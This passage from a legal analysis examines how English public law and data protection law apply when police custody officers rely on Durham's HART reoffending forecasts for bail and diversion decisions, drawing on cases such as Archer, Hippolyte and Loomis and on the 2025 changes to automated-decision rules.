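Durham used HART for Checkpoint, but an invented bail case shows how much the forecast could contribute under section 38. Late on a Saturday, the police, with a prosecutor's authorisation, charge a 26-year-old man with burgling a closed shop. He has 14 convictions, mostly for theft, and missed a court hearing three years ago. He lives with his disabled mother and is her main carer. He began drug treatment two weeks ago. HART forecasts high risk, with 300 of its 509 votes.

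The officer first considers the grounds in section 38:

| Ground for refusing bail | Facts in this case | Does the forecast answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name or address unknown or doubtful | His mother has confirmed both | No |
| He will fail to appear in court | One missed hearing, three years ago | No |
| Detention is necessary to prevent an offence | Long theft record, but a stable home and new treatment | Partly |
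| Detention is necessary to take a drug sample | Staff can take it shortly; this ground expires six hours after charge | No |
| Detention is necessary to prevent injury or damage | Applies only to non-imprisonable offences, so not to burglary | Not applicable |
| Detention is necessary to prevent interference with justice or an investigation | The police already have the CCTV footage, and there are no witnesses | No |
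| Detention is necessary for his own protection | No known threat to him | No |
| The charge is murder | It is not | Not applicable |

The Bail Act considerations then help the officer to assess the grounds that depend on the man's future behaviour:

| Consideration | Facts in this case | Does the forecast answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the offence and probable sentence | Shop burglary at night, with nobody inside | No |
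| Character, record, associations and community ties | 14 convictions; lives with his mother | Partly: it reflects his record in Durham but not his ties |
| Pregnancy, caring duties or domestic abuse | Main carer for his mother | No |
| Behaviour on earlier bail | One missed hearing | No |
| Strength of the evidence | Unclear CCTV footage and one fingerprint | No |
| Risk of injury to others | No violence on his record | Partly: high risk means a serious offence, but over two years |
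| Anything else relevant | New drug treatment | No |

The forecast does not fully settle any of these points. It is most relevant to the risk of another offence, but even there it mostly repeats information the officer already has, because most of HART's predictors came from the person's history with the police. An officer who reads the man's record and then treats the high forecast as a further reason to detain him may be counting the same convictions twice.

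A custody officer could reasonably release this man with a night-time curfew and a ban on entering the shopping area. The police cannot order electronic monitoring, so the officer would have to judge whether the man would comply without it. Detention would be easier to justify if he had said in interview that he needed money for drugs that night. That would be evidence of what he might do in the next few hours, and HART had no access to it.

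Geoffrey Barnes's example of the man caught with drugs at 3am has a similar problem. The reason to hold him was to make sure he attended court, and HART did not forecast whether suspects would do so.

### The reasons in the custody record

Section 38 requires an officer who refuses bail to record the grounds in writing. That record can matter a great deal, as the Court of Appeal's November 2021 decision in *Archer v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* shows.

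Archer was 15 when people he described as gang members stabbed him in the back and head in February 2012. Five days later, the police arrested him for violent disorder and possession of an offensive weapon. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Detention of a minor for his own protection* (2020), he entered a cell at 7:25am, the police had charged him by 7:45pm, and a sergeant refused him bail at 7:53pm. The sergeant recorded a belief that further detention was necessary for Archer's own protection.

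Archer accepted that section 38, taken alone, permitted the detention, as 7BR's *Adam Clemens successfully defends the Met Commissioner in landmark human rights incompatibility* (2020) explains. 7BR is the barristers' chambers that represented the police. Archer argued instead that detaining someone for their own protection breached the right to liberty in Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The High Court and the Court of Appeal rejected the claim.

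The Court of Appeal nevertheless set strict limits on such detention. According to *Custody officer’s power to deny bail after charge*, a note on the case by the law firm Weightmans, the detention must be short and requires exceptional circumstances connected with the offence and its context. The police must have no other reasonable way to protect the person. For a child, detention must be a last resort.

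Archer's detention met those conditions largely because of what the sergeant had written in the record. The sergeant linked the refusal to the circumstances of the arrest and feared that Archer might be attacked again or carry out a revenge attack. By the time of the litigation, the sergeant could not remember Archer or the detention and could describe only the general shortage of secure accommodation for children in the area, which the Court of Appeal said the High Court judge should have taken into account. Without specific reasons in the record, the police would have had little evidence of why they had held this particular boy.

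*Archer* concerned detention for a person's own protection, so its limits do not automatically apply to detention to prevent an offence. But its practical lesson about recording reasons still applies. "HART forecast: high" would be a poor record because it omits the current offence, the period of risk and the alternatives to detention, and two suspects in very different situations could have the same entry.

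Oswald draws a similar standard from older cases on public decisions, in which courts have required officials to give reasons that leave no substantial doubt about why they decided as they did. Oswald argues that an official who has used a forecast should state any disagreement with it in their reasons and, if they followed it anyway, explain why. A sergeant could meet that standard in two or three sentences, provided they had considered the alternatives before writing.

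### Independent judgement before any software

Under the statute, the custody officer is supposed to test each case separately, but Dehaghani (2017) found in *Automatic authorisation* that officers usually authorised detention with little or no discussion. Dehaghani spent about three months in each of two English custody suites and made more than 200 observations. In that time, no custody officer refused to detain a suspect whom a colleague had brought to the desk.

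In one case, a custody officer doubted the grounds for detaining a man suspected of aggravated burglary. The officer sent the suspect away from the desk, told the arresting officer that the account was not convincing, and suggested linking two alleged offences to strengthen it. The two officers talked elsewhere, and the custody officer then authorised detention.

Dehaghani recorded only one refusal, and it happened by telephone. An officer asked whether to bring in a 15-year-old arrested with cannabis, and the custody officer suggested releasing the child on bail from the street, possibly followed by a caution. A custody officer also told Dehaghani about a 75-year-old drunk driver whom officers charged and took home to his wife because a night in a cell would have been too traumatic. In both cases the custody officer could choose the gentler option without contradicting a colleague.

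Interviews with 23 of the officers suggest why refusals were rare. One described a queue of suspects at the desk and said, "I just haven't got the time to fight." Others expected detectives to take a refusal up the ranks until a superintendent overruled it. The referral procedure in section 39(6) may protect a custody officer from an improper order, but these officers saw it as a reason not to argue.

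The findings match earlier research. Dehaghani cites a 1991 study by Mike McConville, Andrew Sanders and Roger Leng, in which custody officers did not regard detention as a separate decision once an arrest was lawful. Transform Justice (2023), a charity that campaigns on the justice system, reported that investigators present custody officers with a virtual "fait accompli".

The courts have put little pressure on custody officers to change their practice. In a 1999 case, they accepted that a custody officer could assume that an arrest was lawful, and in later judgments they have been reluctant to question the officer's view that detention was necessary. Dehaghani also doubts that the necessity test is workable. If "necessary" meant that the police had no other practicable way to obtain the evidence, custody officers would have to refuse to detain many people who had been lawfully arrested.

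This evidence is limited because Dehaghani studied only two suites, chosen partly for convenience, in 2014 and 2015, and did not directly ask interviewees about authorising detention. The observations also mainly concern the first decision to detain, which depends on evidence and where HART's forecast was irrelevant. Custody officers may think more independently about bail or an out-of-court disposal, when the investigation is further along and a colleague is no longer waiting at the desk.

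Still, the officers in the research almost always accepted what a colleague had already decided, even though they had a statutory duty to decide for themselves and no model to influence them. This makes it harder to assume that HART would have interrupted a habit of careful, independent decision-making. A low forecast might have given a hesitant sergeant some support for releasing a suspect after charge, while a high forecast would have added one more reason to agree with an investigator who wanted the suspect kept in custody.

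## When does following the forecast become unlawful?

A custody officer can lawfully act on a forecast they agree with. The decision becomes unlawful when the forecast replaces a judgement that PACE requires the officer to make. English courts developed these rules for ministers and councils, long before police forces had forecasting models. They apply to public officials with discretion, meaning a power to choose between options on the facts of each case.

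Someone affected by a decision can ask the High Court to review it. The judge examines how the official made the decision, not whether the suspect deserved bail or a place on Checkpoint. If the official broke one of the rules, the court normally cancels the decision and sends the case back for the official to decide again.

### Policies that leave no room for exceptions

The rule against fettering stops officials from treating a policy as if it settled every case in advance. Lord Justice Singh restated the rule in the Court of Appeal's *Hippolyte v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), along with its leading authority, *British Oxygen*, a House of Lords case reported in 1971. The Board of Trade could give companies grants for capital spending, but its policy was to refuse grants for any item that cost less than £25. It refused British Oxygen a grant for gas cylinders, on which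 the company had spent more than £4 million at about £20 each. The company lost its case because the Board could have a strict policy if it remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, and it had carefully considered the company's arguments.

Jeanell Hippolyte won her case against the Home Office over her application to settle in the UK under the Windrush Scheme. The scheme helps Commonwealth citizens who arrived many years ago, and some of their children, to secure their immigration status. She met most of the conditions but not the one on continuous residence. The Home Office also had a general discretion to let her stay, but it told her lawyers that using it was not appropriate "as mandatory requirements have not been met". Singh read "as" to mean "because". Officials had not considered an exception because she did not meet the policy, so they had never exercised the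 discretion.

A custody record that read "not suitable for Checkpoint as forecast high" would have much the same fault. *Discretion restated* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Capsticks, warns public bodies against this "computer says no" approach as they automate more of their work.

The residence condition also resembles the moderate-risk rule because both rely on a proxy. The High Court judge had called continuous residence a "proxy" for strong ties to the UK, and Singh held that the Home Office should have considered Hippolyte's argument that she had those ties anyway. A moderate forecast was a proxy for being likely enough to reoffend to be worth a navigator's time, but unlikely to commit a serious crime. If a sergeant had good evidence that a suspect with a high forecast fitted that description, the force should have been willing to consider it.

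Hippolyte won only the right to have officials consider her case properly. Singh stressed that the Home Office might lawfully refuse her again, and accepted that immigration law has no "near miss" principle. By analogy, a suspect who missed a moderate forecast by one tree's vote would have no right to a place on Checkpoint, but could ask the force to consider an exception.

The Court of Appeal had held in an earlier case that the test is whether officials are in reality prepared to make exceptions, so a policy can be lawful even if it contains none on paper. Routledge's protocol for Checkpoint made a moderate forecast a condition of entry, without exceptions, but Urwin told MPs that sergeants sometimes placed people on the programme against the forecast. Durham has a reasonable defence if they did so after considering individual cases. But if they felt free to do so only occasionally, a suspect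 whose case nobody considered would have a good argument against the force.

Durham could also argue that a trial with limited places needs firm entry rules, and a court might give it more latitude than the Home Office received. The Immigration Rules are exempt from the rule against fettering because the government must lay them before Parliament, but Durham could not rely on that exemption because Checkpoint's entry conditions were the force's own policy.

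### Handing the decision to someone else

An official who holds a discretion must also make the decision personally, or through someone the law allows to make it. Oswald cites a 1992 case about a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) cites an older case, *Lavender*, in which a housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel under a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court cancelled the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

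Oswald suggests that staff who rely on a model unthinkingly may be fettering their discretion if the public body built the model itself, or delegating the decision unlawfully if an outside company built or runs it. HART fits neither case exactly, because a Cambridge criminologist built it with the force from the force's own records. Fettering is the more natural complaint, since the force chose the model and the rule that gave the forecast its effect.

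McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that an algorithm does not hold discretion. The danger is that it changes the relationships between the people involved. At Durham, a sergeant who followed every forecast would have been deferring to the managers who set the entry rule and to the people who decided how to weight the model's errors.

Suppose two sergeants each refuse bail to a man with a high forecast. One reads the man's record, asks where he will sleep, considers a curfew and concludes that he would probably break it that night. The other looks only at the forecast before filling in the form. Only the second sergeant has clearly failed to exercise discretion, but the outcome alone would not show this because both men stay in the cells.

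### Relevance in statistics and in law

Officials must consider the factors the law makes relevant and ignore those it makes irrelevant. In *Venables* (1997), the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary had acted unlawfully in setting the minimum term for two boys convicted of murder, because he had taken account of newspaper campaigns and public demands.

Statisticians use "relevant" differently from lawyers. Oswald quotes Richard Berk, an American criminologist who develops forecasting models, as writing that shoe size could be a predictor of reoffending if it improved the forecast, regardless of why it did. A lawyer would ask whether an official could properly consider shoe size at all.

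Most of HART's predictors would pass that test, because 26 of the 34 describe a person's history with the police. The Mosaic code is harder to defend. A sergeant who wrote that a man's type of neighbourhood counted against bail would invite a legal challenge. The same fact is less visible inside a forecast, but it still affects the decision if the sergeant relies on the forecast. Oswald expects courts to tolerate predictors that have an explainable, unbiased link to the purpose in hand, so a challenge to one code out of 34 might well fail.

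Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, object that HART's developers used arrest data but described the result as a forecast of offending. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and many arrests do not lead to a charge or conviction. Yeung and Harkens argue that a forecast of re-arrest may therefore be legally irrelevant where a statute refers to future offences, and that it cannot on its own justify keeping someone in custody.

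A re-arrest forecast cannot be enough by itself to justify an officer's decision, but it is less clear that the officer must ignore it. An increased chance of arrest is some evidence of an increased chance of offending, and PACE lets officers consider a suspect's record, which has similar defects. Calling the output a re-arrest forecast, as Yeung and Harkens recommend, would at least show the officer how much it can prove.

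Kazim and Tomlinson identify two further ways that relying on a computer could become an error of law. First, an official might use an output for a decision it was never meant to support, such as using HART to decide bail if its purpose was to select people for Checkpoint. Second, an official might make too few inquiries. HART used no national records, so a sergeant who accepted a low-risk forecast without checking the Police National Computer could miss a long criminal record elsewhere, and might breach the duty to find out the relevant facts.

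### Explaining a decision that used a forecast

English law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes often impose one, and courts add one where fairness requires it. In *Doody*, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who set a prisoner's minimum term had to show "how his mind is working". Oswald argues that a person who has used an algorithm should have to do the same. She cites a 2017 Supreme Court judgment that the standard of reasons should not depend on the procedure behind the decision, so using a complicated model would not justify a less adequate explanation.

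The officer must give reasons for the decision, but can do so without knowing or explaining what each of the model's 509 trees predicted. Fairness can also require officials to tell a person the "gist" of the case against them in time to answer it. Oswald suggests that for a risk forecast this could mean the most important factors behind it. If a suspect learned that the forecast relied heavily on old intelligence reports, for example, he could say that they were about his brother, whereas the label "high risk" alone would give him nothing specific to dispute.

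Berk and a co-author doubted that such explanations help, and asked what a judge would do with one. Oswald answered that the decision-maker needs one to check whether the forecast has a flaw that would also affect the decision. Yeung and Harkens could not find out whether Durham's officers automatically received any explanation with the forecast.

PACE requires an officer to record the grounds in writing when authorising detention or refusing bail after charge. Those provisions do not require written reasons for leaving someone out of a diversion programme. This was the decision HART affected most, so a suspect might never learn that a forecast had counted against them.

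A police force that records no reasons when it makes a decision may struggle to justify it later. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court justice, warned in his lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025) that public bodies using automated systems may try to justify decisions afterwards, and noted that courts have resisted this.

### Oswald's three rules for algorithms

Oswald rewrote these principles as three rules for public bodies that use algorithms. The rules are a non-binding academic proposal, but they show what the older cases would mean in practice.

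- **Reasons.** The public body should work out when people will need an explanation of the output, for example because it may be wrong or because someone's rights are at stake. The detail should depend on who needs the explanation, the context and how much the decision matters.
- **Relevance.** The official should consider whether the model's inputs have an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose, how accurate it is in live use, how important the factors outside it are, and how uncertain the causal links are.
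- **Discretion.** The official must remain free to consider relevant factors that nobody thought of when building the model, and to ask whether the model was designed for this decision. A public body should not use an algorithm where it would prevent this.

Durham did quite well on openness, since it let Urwin publish the predictors and the error rates. A sergeant would find the rule on relevance hard to follow alone. Only about a third of high forecasts in the 2013 test preceded a serious offence, and the force would have to supply that figure because nobody at a custody desk can work it out. Oswald accepts that a parole board has time for such detail but an officer at a domestic violence call may not. A custody officer has less time than a parole board but usually more than an officer at such a call, and the suspect's liberty may be at stake.

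Applying the moderate-risk rule as written would break the rule on discretion. A sergeant could identify a new factor in a suspect's favour, but it would make no difference if the suspect was forecast to be high risk.

### Choices made before the officer sees a forecast

Yeung and Harkens divide building a model into four steps: choosing the data, training the model, testing it, and designing the screen that shows officials the result. They argue that developers make legal choices at each step, often without realising it. Before the officer sees a forecast, other people have decided what counts as an offence and which mistakes matter most.

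Yeung and Harkens mainly criticise HART because Durham preferred errors that overestimate a suspect's risk to errors that underestimate it. Criminal courts have the opposite priority, and accept that some guilty people will go free so that innocent people are not convicted. Yeung and Harkens argue that Durham's weighting violated an arrested person's right to the presumption of innocence, and that a model used for detention should treat false alarms as the more serious error.

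This argument is persuasive for detention, which can take away an unconvicted person's liberty. It is weaker for Checkpoint, because a suspect left out of the programme faced prosecution with the full protection of a trial. The presumption of innocence also does not bar every prediction about an unconvicted person, since Parliament expressly lets officers refuse bail to prevent offences.

They make another criticism that applies directly to Checkpoint. The programme excluded people with low forecasts as well as those with high ones, so the error HART's builders most wanted to avoid, mistaking a high-risk person for a low-risk one, made no difference to who was eligible. Only errors that moved someone into or out of the moderate group affected eligibility, and these could admit a future serious offender or exclude a suitable person. HART's weighting of errors therefore did not fit the programme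 well, and a custody sergeant could not correct it.

A sergeant who thinks carefully about each forecast still relies on these earlier choices. The sergeant can act lawfully only if the force made those choices lawfully, or has told the sergeant enough to allow for them.

### The case for giving forecasts more weight

Officials can face legal challenge for ignoring a policy as well as for following it too rigidly. *Hippolyte* quotes an earlier judgment that a public authority may be challenged if it acts inconsistently with its own policy. If Durham told suspects that a moderate forecast made them eligible and a sergeant then arbitrarily refused one of them, that suspect could fairly complain.

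Consistency is also valuable in itself. Lord Sales argued that automated systems can promote the rule of law by applying rules uniformly, whereas people sometimes decide on a whim without realising it. HART would give two suspects with the same recorded details the same forecast, whichever sergeant was on duty. In an earlier lecture, *Information Law and Automated Governance* (Sales, 2023), he quoted a claim that such a tool predicted reoffending more accurately than experienced police officers.

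Consistent forecasts can still lead to unfair or inconsistent decisions. Two people with identical entries in HART's 34 fields may differ in ways that matter in law, such as one of them caring for a disabled parent. Under a 1962 case that Oswald cites, authorities may not pursue consistency "at the expense of the merits of individual cases".

The psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl argue that if an equation predicts that a student will succeed at dental school and a committee with the same facts predicts failure, the school cannot follow both and should follow whichever method is right more often. Oswald finds this hard to fault when both sides have the same facts and the decision depends only on the prediction. But a custody officer will often have facts the algorithm lacks, and has to decide whether detention is necessary, which the algorithm does not predict.

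Officials routinely rely on experts, and courts do not expect a sergeant to repeat a doctor's examination. Oswald distinguishes this from relying on an algorithm because doctors are professionally regulated and must be able to justify their advice. A sergeant can ask a doctor why a detainee is unfit for interview, and the doctor can reconsider on hearing something new, but HART could not explain or reconsider its forecasts. Yeung and Harkens add that judges should be wary of treating data-driven tools as equivalent to older methods, because they are more opaque, work at a larger scale and encourage over-reliance.

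Officers might one day be legally required to consider a forecast. In 2018, the High Court overturned the Parole Board's decision to release John Worboys, a taxi driver convicted of sexual offences against passengers, because the Board had not looked into further allegations against him. Oswald wonders whether courts will one day expect such inquiries to include an algorithmic risk assessment.

A legal duty to consider algorithmic forecasts seems some way off for custody officers. Grace (2019), in *Algorithmic impropriety in UK policing?*, cites the legal scholar Timothy Endicott's distinction between matters that the law specifically requires an official to consider and matters that are only part of good reasoning. Endicott thinks courts should hesitate to intervene over the second kind. Neither PACE nor the Bail Act mentions algorithmic forecasts, so an officer can probably consider one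 but need not ask for one. Ignoring a forecast without a reason would be riskier if force policy is to provide one. An officer who had to consider the forecast would still not have to follow it.

### Loomis and the "not determinative" test

No English court appears to have ruled on a forecast used in police custody. In 2019, Grace found no UK case law on algorithms used in comparably serious public decisions, and Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023 that the courts had not yet applied these principles to over-reliance on automated systems. Judges have considered other police technology, such as live facial recognition in South Wales, but that case did not involve a custody officer's discretion.

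The best-known foreign case is *State v Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had received a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner kept its workings secret. Grace reports that the court found no breach of his constitutional right to due process, because the score was not "determinative" and the judge kept enough discretion. But the court recognised that the score compared Loomis with a group and did not predict what he himself would do. It also noted concerns that such tools may disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk.

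Grace, who had written about HART with its developers, expects UK courts to readily accept the same distinction. Calling a model advisory would then weaken any claim that officials had delegated their decision to it. Grace hopes that strong evidence that the model determined outcomes in practice would still support a claim of fettering.

Durham would have been in a better position than Wisconsin on secrecy, because it disclosed HART's method and predictors, but in a worse one on whether the score determined the decision. Checkpoint's protocol made a high or low forecast enough to exclude a suspect, whereas no rule required Loomis's judge to impose a particular sentence for a particular score. A sentencing judge also hears from a defence lawyer and gives reasons in open court, while a sergeant may decide late at night with a queue at the desk.

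The "not determinative" test is hard to enforce because it depends on what went on in the official's mind. An official can sincerely believe that a score was only one factor when it was the main one. If sergeants followed 500 forecasts out of 500, a court could reasonably suspect that they had stopped deciding for themselves. But if they followed 450, that figure alone would not show whether they deferred too often or the forecasts were usually sensible.

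Judicial review procedure makes the problem worse. Lord Sales points out that it normally involves no witnesses in court and no general exchange of documents, and relies on the public body to explain the facts candidly. A suspect may therefore be unable to find out how often officers departed from the forecast. Even Durham had no figures to give MPs for how often sergeants placed people on Checkpoint against the forecast.

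### Who answers for a wrong decision?

The custody officer makes the decision, but a legal claim would normally be against the chief constable. Section 88 of the Police Act 1996 makes chief constables liable for unlawful conduct by officers under their direction and control. In *Archer*, for example, the sergeant refused bail, but the defendant was the head of the Metropolitan Police.

This suits a case about a forecast, because the chief constable is also responsible for the force's policies. Durham decided to use HART, chose which errors to avoid and required a moderate forecast for entry to Checkpoint, so it could not reasonably blame a sergeant for following that rule. The developers had no powers under PACE, so a suspect would have no obvious public law claim against them. Yeung and Harkens argue that technical developers cannot be expected to understand public law and should work closely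 with lawyers, which leaves the force to make sure they do.

The officer could still face internal criticism or misconduct proceedings. The College of Policing's principle of judging decisions by the circumstances at the time may not reassure an officer who releases someone despite a high forecast, because if that person then commits a serious offence, the file will contain a warning that the officer did not follow.

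Even a suspect with a strong claim may gain little from it. In judicial review, a court must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. Under *Hippolyte*, this is harder for the authorities to show when an official never exercised the discretion, because the judge would have to guess what the official would have decided. A night in custody also ends long before any hearing, and in *Archer* the Court of Appeal gave judgment almost ten years after the detention.

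If the detention itself was unlawful, the suspect could claim damages for false imprisonment. In *Lumba* (2011), a case about immigration detention under a secret policy, the Supreme Court found false imprisonment but awarded only nominal damages, because the Home Office could and would have lawfully detained the claimants anyway. A police force could similarly argue for nominal damages if a careful sergeant would also have kept the suspect in custody.

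### No referral when the forecast disagrees

The referral procedure in section 39(6) of PACE covers a superior's conflicting direction but not a conflicting forecast, probably because a forecast is not a direction and has no rank. The officer can disagree with it without anyone's permission.

The position changes if a senior officer orders a sergeant to follow the forecast. If a sergeant would have released a man, but an inspector says to keep him in custody because HART rates him high risk, the sergeant must refer the matter. It is less clear whether this duty applies to a standing order to follow every high-risk forecast. Section 39(6) covers directions about a person in police detention, and a force could argue that a general policy is not such a direction. The suspect could still challenge the policy as a fetter on the sergeant's discretion.

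The lack of a referral procedure could make it easier to disagree with a forecast than with a colleague. Some of the officers Dehaghani interviewed saw a referral as a fight they would lose, and a sergeant can depart from a forecast without making one. But a referral also brings a disagreement to someone else's attention. A sergeant who doubts a forecast and follows it anyway may leave no record of the doubt. Unless the force requires officers to record their own view, a suspect who later claims that the forecast decided the case will have little evidence.

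## When does the law treat the decision as the machine's?

A suspect can also use data protection law to challenge a decision based on a forecast. The rule against fettering concerns how an official used a discretion, while this challenge depends on whether any person was meaningfully involved in the decision. If nobody was, the law treats the decision as based solely on automated processing, even if a sergeant's name is on the form, and the force owes the suspect extra duties.

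Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* sets the rule for the police and covers personal data used for law enforcement. Businesses and most public services follow a separate regime, the UK GDPR. Sections 50A to 50D, which govern automated decisions by the police, have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Durham had stopped using HART years earlier, so these sections matter for any similar tool a force might adopt now.

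### The rule before 2026

Sections 50A to 50D replaced sections 49 and 50. Under the old rule, the police could not take a significant decision solely by automated means unless the law required or authorised it. When a force took such a decision, it had to tell the person, who then had a month to ask the force to reconsider or to take a new decision with human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, still sets out the old rule in its guidance for the police, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, which is marked as under review.

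The old sections did not define "solely", so a force could argue that any human signature took a decision outside them. The regulator, the ICO, disagreed, writing in an earlier blog post that human reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation and needed the authority and competence to go against it. This was the ICO's interpretation, and the Act did not spell it out.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* tightened the definition of a solely automated decision by writing the need for meaningful human involvement into the statute, but it also removed the general ban on such decisions. Data protection law now allows a force to take them if it provides certain safeguards, and the ban remains only for decisions that use sensitive data. *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, a post on the law blog Inside Privacy, quotes the ICO's description of the parallel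 change to the UK GDPR as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

PACE gives custody decisions to the custody officer, so a force cannot hand them to software. A force that let a model refuse bail could provide every safeguard in the 2018 Act and still act unlawfully.

### Human involvement and profiling

Under section 50A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but the 2025 Act's different test for the intelligence services helps to clarify it. A decision by those services counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Under that test, a decision would not be entirely automated if a sergeant could have rejected the forecast but never looked at the case. Parliament chose different words for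 the police in the same section of the 2025 Act, so an unused opportunity to intervene is very unlikely to count as meaningful involvement.

Anyone applying the police test must also consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates or predicts aspects of a person, such as behaviour or reliability. HART's forecasts clearly fit this definition. Heavy reliance on profiling makes meaningful human involvement harder to show, but it does not automatically make a decision solely automated, because the Act sets no limit on such reliance.

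### Which decisions are significant

The police rules apply only to a decision that has an adverse legal effect, or a similarly significant adverse effect, on the person. The UK GDPR also covers favourable legal effects. Refusing bail is adverse because the person stays locked up. Releasing a suspect because of a low-risk forecast does not adversely affect the suspect, so the suspect's victim could not use these sections to complain about it.

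Exclusion from Checkpoint is less clear. An excluded suspect lost a chance to avoid prosecution, which seems serious enough to count, particularly after a high forecast, when the protocol's next step was to prosecute. A suspect with a low forecast might have received a caution anyway and lost much less. Durham could also have argued that nobody had a right to a place and that excluded suspects simply went through the ordinary process. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO advises organisations that cannot reliably tell who is seriously affected to apply the safeguards to everyone.

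### Sensitive data

Section 50B keeps a ban on solely automated decisions based even partly on sensitive data. Sensitive data covers ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. It does not cover criminal records, so most of HART's predictors would fall outside it. The Mosaic code might be covered, because one of its categories was "Asian Heritage". A suspect could argue that this revealed ethnic origin, and the force could reply that the code described a type of household or neighbourhood, not the suspect.

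The ban would matter more for a model that used health data, which HART did not. Section 50B would cover such a model, so the police force using it would have to involve a person meaningfully in every adverse decision or meet one of two exceptions.

One exception applies if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision. Checkpoint's sergeants asked for consent only after the forecast, and that consent covered only joining the programme. The other exception applies if the law requires or authorises the decision. A force could cite PACE, but PACE authorises a custody officer to decide, and it would be odd to read it as permitting a decision in which no officer took a meaningful part.

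### Safeguards, and when the police can skip them

If a significant decision is solely automated, section 50C requires the force to give the person information about it and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of its draft guidance, the ICO distinguishes human intervention from human involvement. Involvement happens while the decision is being made and can prevent it from being solely automated, whereas intervention is a review afterwards, at the person's request.

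The draft calls for information about the particular decision, not just a general privacy notice. The organisation should explain which factors contributed and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. For a HART forecast, that could have meant telling a suspect about the number of intelligence reports and Experian's Mosaic profile. PACE does not require the police to give written reasons for excluding someone from a diversion programme, so a suspect excluded by software could be entitled to a fuller explanation than one excluded by a sergeant.

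Police forces have a reason to call their models advisory, because none of the duties in section 50C applies if a sergeant was meaningfully involved in the decision. The suspect may then never learn enough to dispute the claim that the sergeant was meaningfully involved.

The safeguards also work badly for short periods of detention. The ICO's draft allows an organisation up to a month to respond to a challenge, or three months in complex cases, but a person refused bail on Saturday night will normally be in court by Monday. Human intervention would have to come within hours to be useful, and a force that could provide it that quickly might as well have an officer consider the case properly at the start. A month's wait would matter less for exclusion from Checkpoint, which did not in itself keep anyone in a cell.

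The police can withhold all four safeguards if an exemption is required for one of five reasons:

- to avoid obstructing an official or legal inquiry, investigation or procedure;
- to avoid prejudicing the prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of crime, or the carrying out of criminal penalties;
- to protect public security;
- to safeguard national security;
- to protect other people's rights and freedoms.

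For example, telling a suspected drug dealer that his forecast reflected 60 intelligence reports could reveal that the police were watching him. That would be a good reason to withhold the number, but a weaker reason to refuse him any chance to make representations, because he could describe his job and family without learning about the reports. The exemption must be "required" for the stated reason, so a general wish to keep a model secret would not be enough.

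A force that uses the exemption must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, whether or not the person asks. *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), the ICO's summary for law enforcement agencies, lists this as a new safeguard. The reviewer must also consider how far the new conclusion relies on profiling, so a second officer who merely reads the same forecast would not meet the duty. The person may not know about the original decision or the review, and would then have no chance to correct a mistake.

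### Ministers' power to define involvement

Section 50D lets the Secretary of State declare by regulation whether human involvement is meaningful in particular kinds of case. The Secretary of State can also use regulations to declare which decisions have a similarly significant effect, and to add to the safeguards. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

Ministers could use this power to protect suspects by providing that an officer who saw only a forecast was not meaningfully involved. They could also reduce protection by treating a sergeant's confirmation on a screen as meaningful involvement. Either way, police forces would know what counts as "meaningful", which the word alone leaves unclear. But accepting confirmation on a screen would settle only the data protection question. The sergeant would still have to exercise the judgement that PACE requires.

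### What the regulator looks for

The ICO's most detailed criteria are in the draft guidance that it published on 31 March 2026. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
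- take account of the relevant data and factors.

This should happen in every case, so occasional spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should record what the person did. Building the system does not count as involvement, because it happens long before anyone considers a particular case. Typing in the data does not count either. Geoffrey Barnes's work on HART and the managers' decision to adopt the moderate-risk rule would therefore not help Durham show that a person had decided an individual suspect's case.

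The draft treats some automatic outcomes as human decisions. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the others, the shop has made the decision, because the machine doesn't evaluate anyone. Durham's moderate-risk rule is different because it had no effect until HART had assessed the suspect. The rule is much closer to the ICO's example of a lettings platform, whose software analyses a person's rental history and behaviour, then allows or blocks a lease. The ICO treats that as the system's own decision.

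These criteria are not yet a firm guide for the police. The draft's introduction, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), limits the draft to the UK GDPR and refers police forces to the separate law enforcement guide, which still describes the old rule. But the UK GDPR and the law enforcement regime define a solely automated decision in the same way, so a court or police force would have good reason to consult the draft.

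The ICO planned to publish the final guidance in winter 2026, according to *Technology*, its list of guidance in development. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to the government's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is also due. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, reports that the code will not be binding and will cover the 2018 Act except for the intelligence services. It should therefore apply to the police. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator was still gathering evidence for the code in autumn 2026.

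### Red, amber and green candidates

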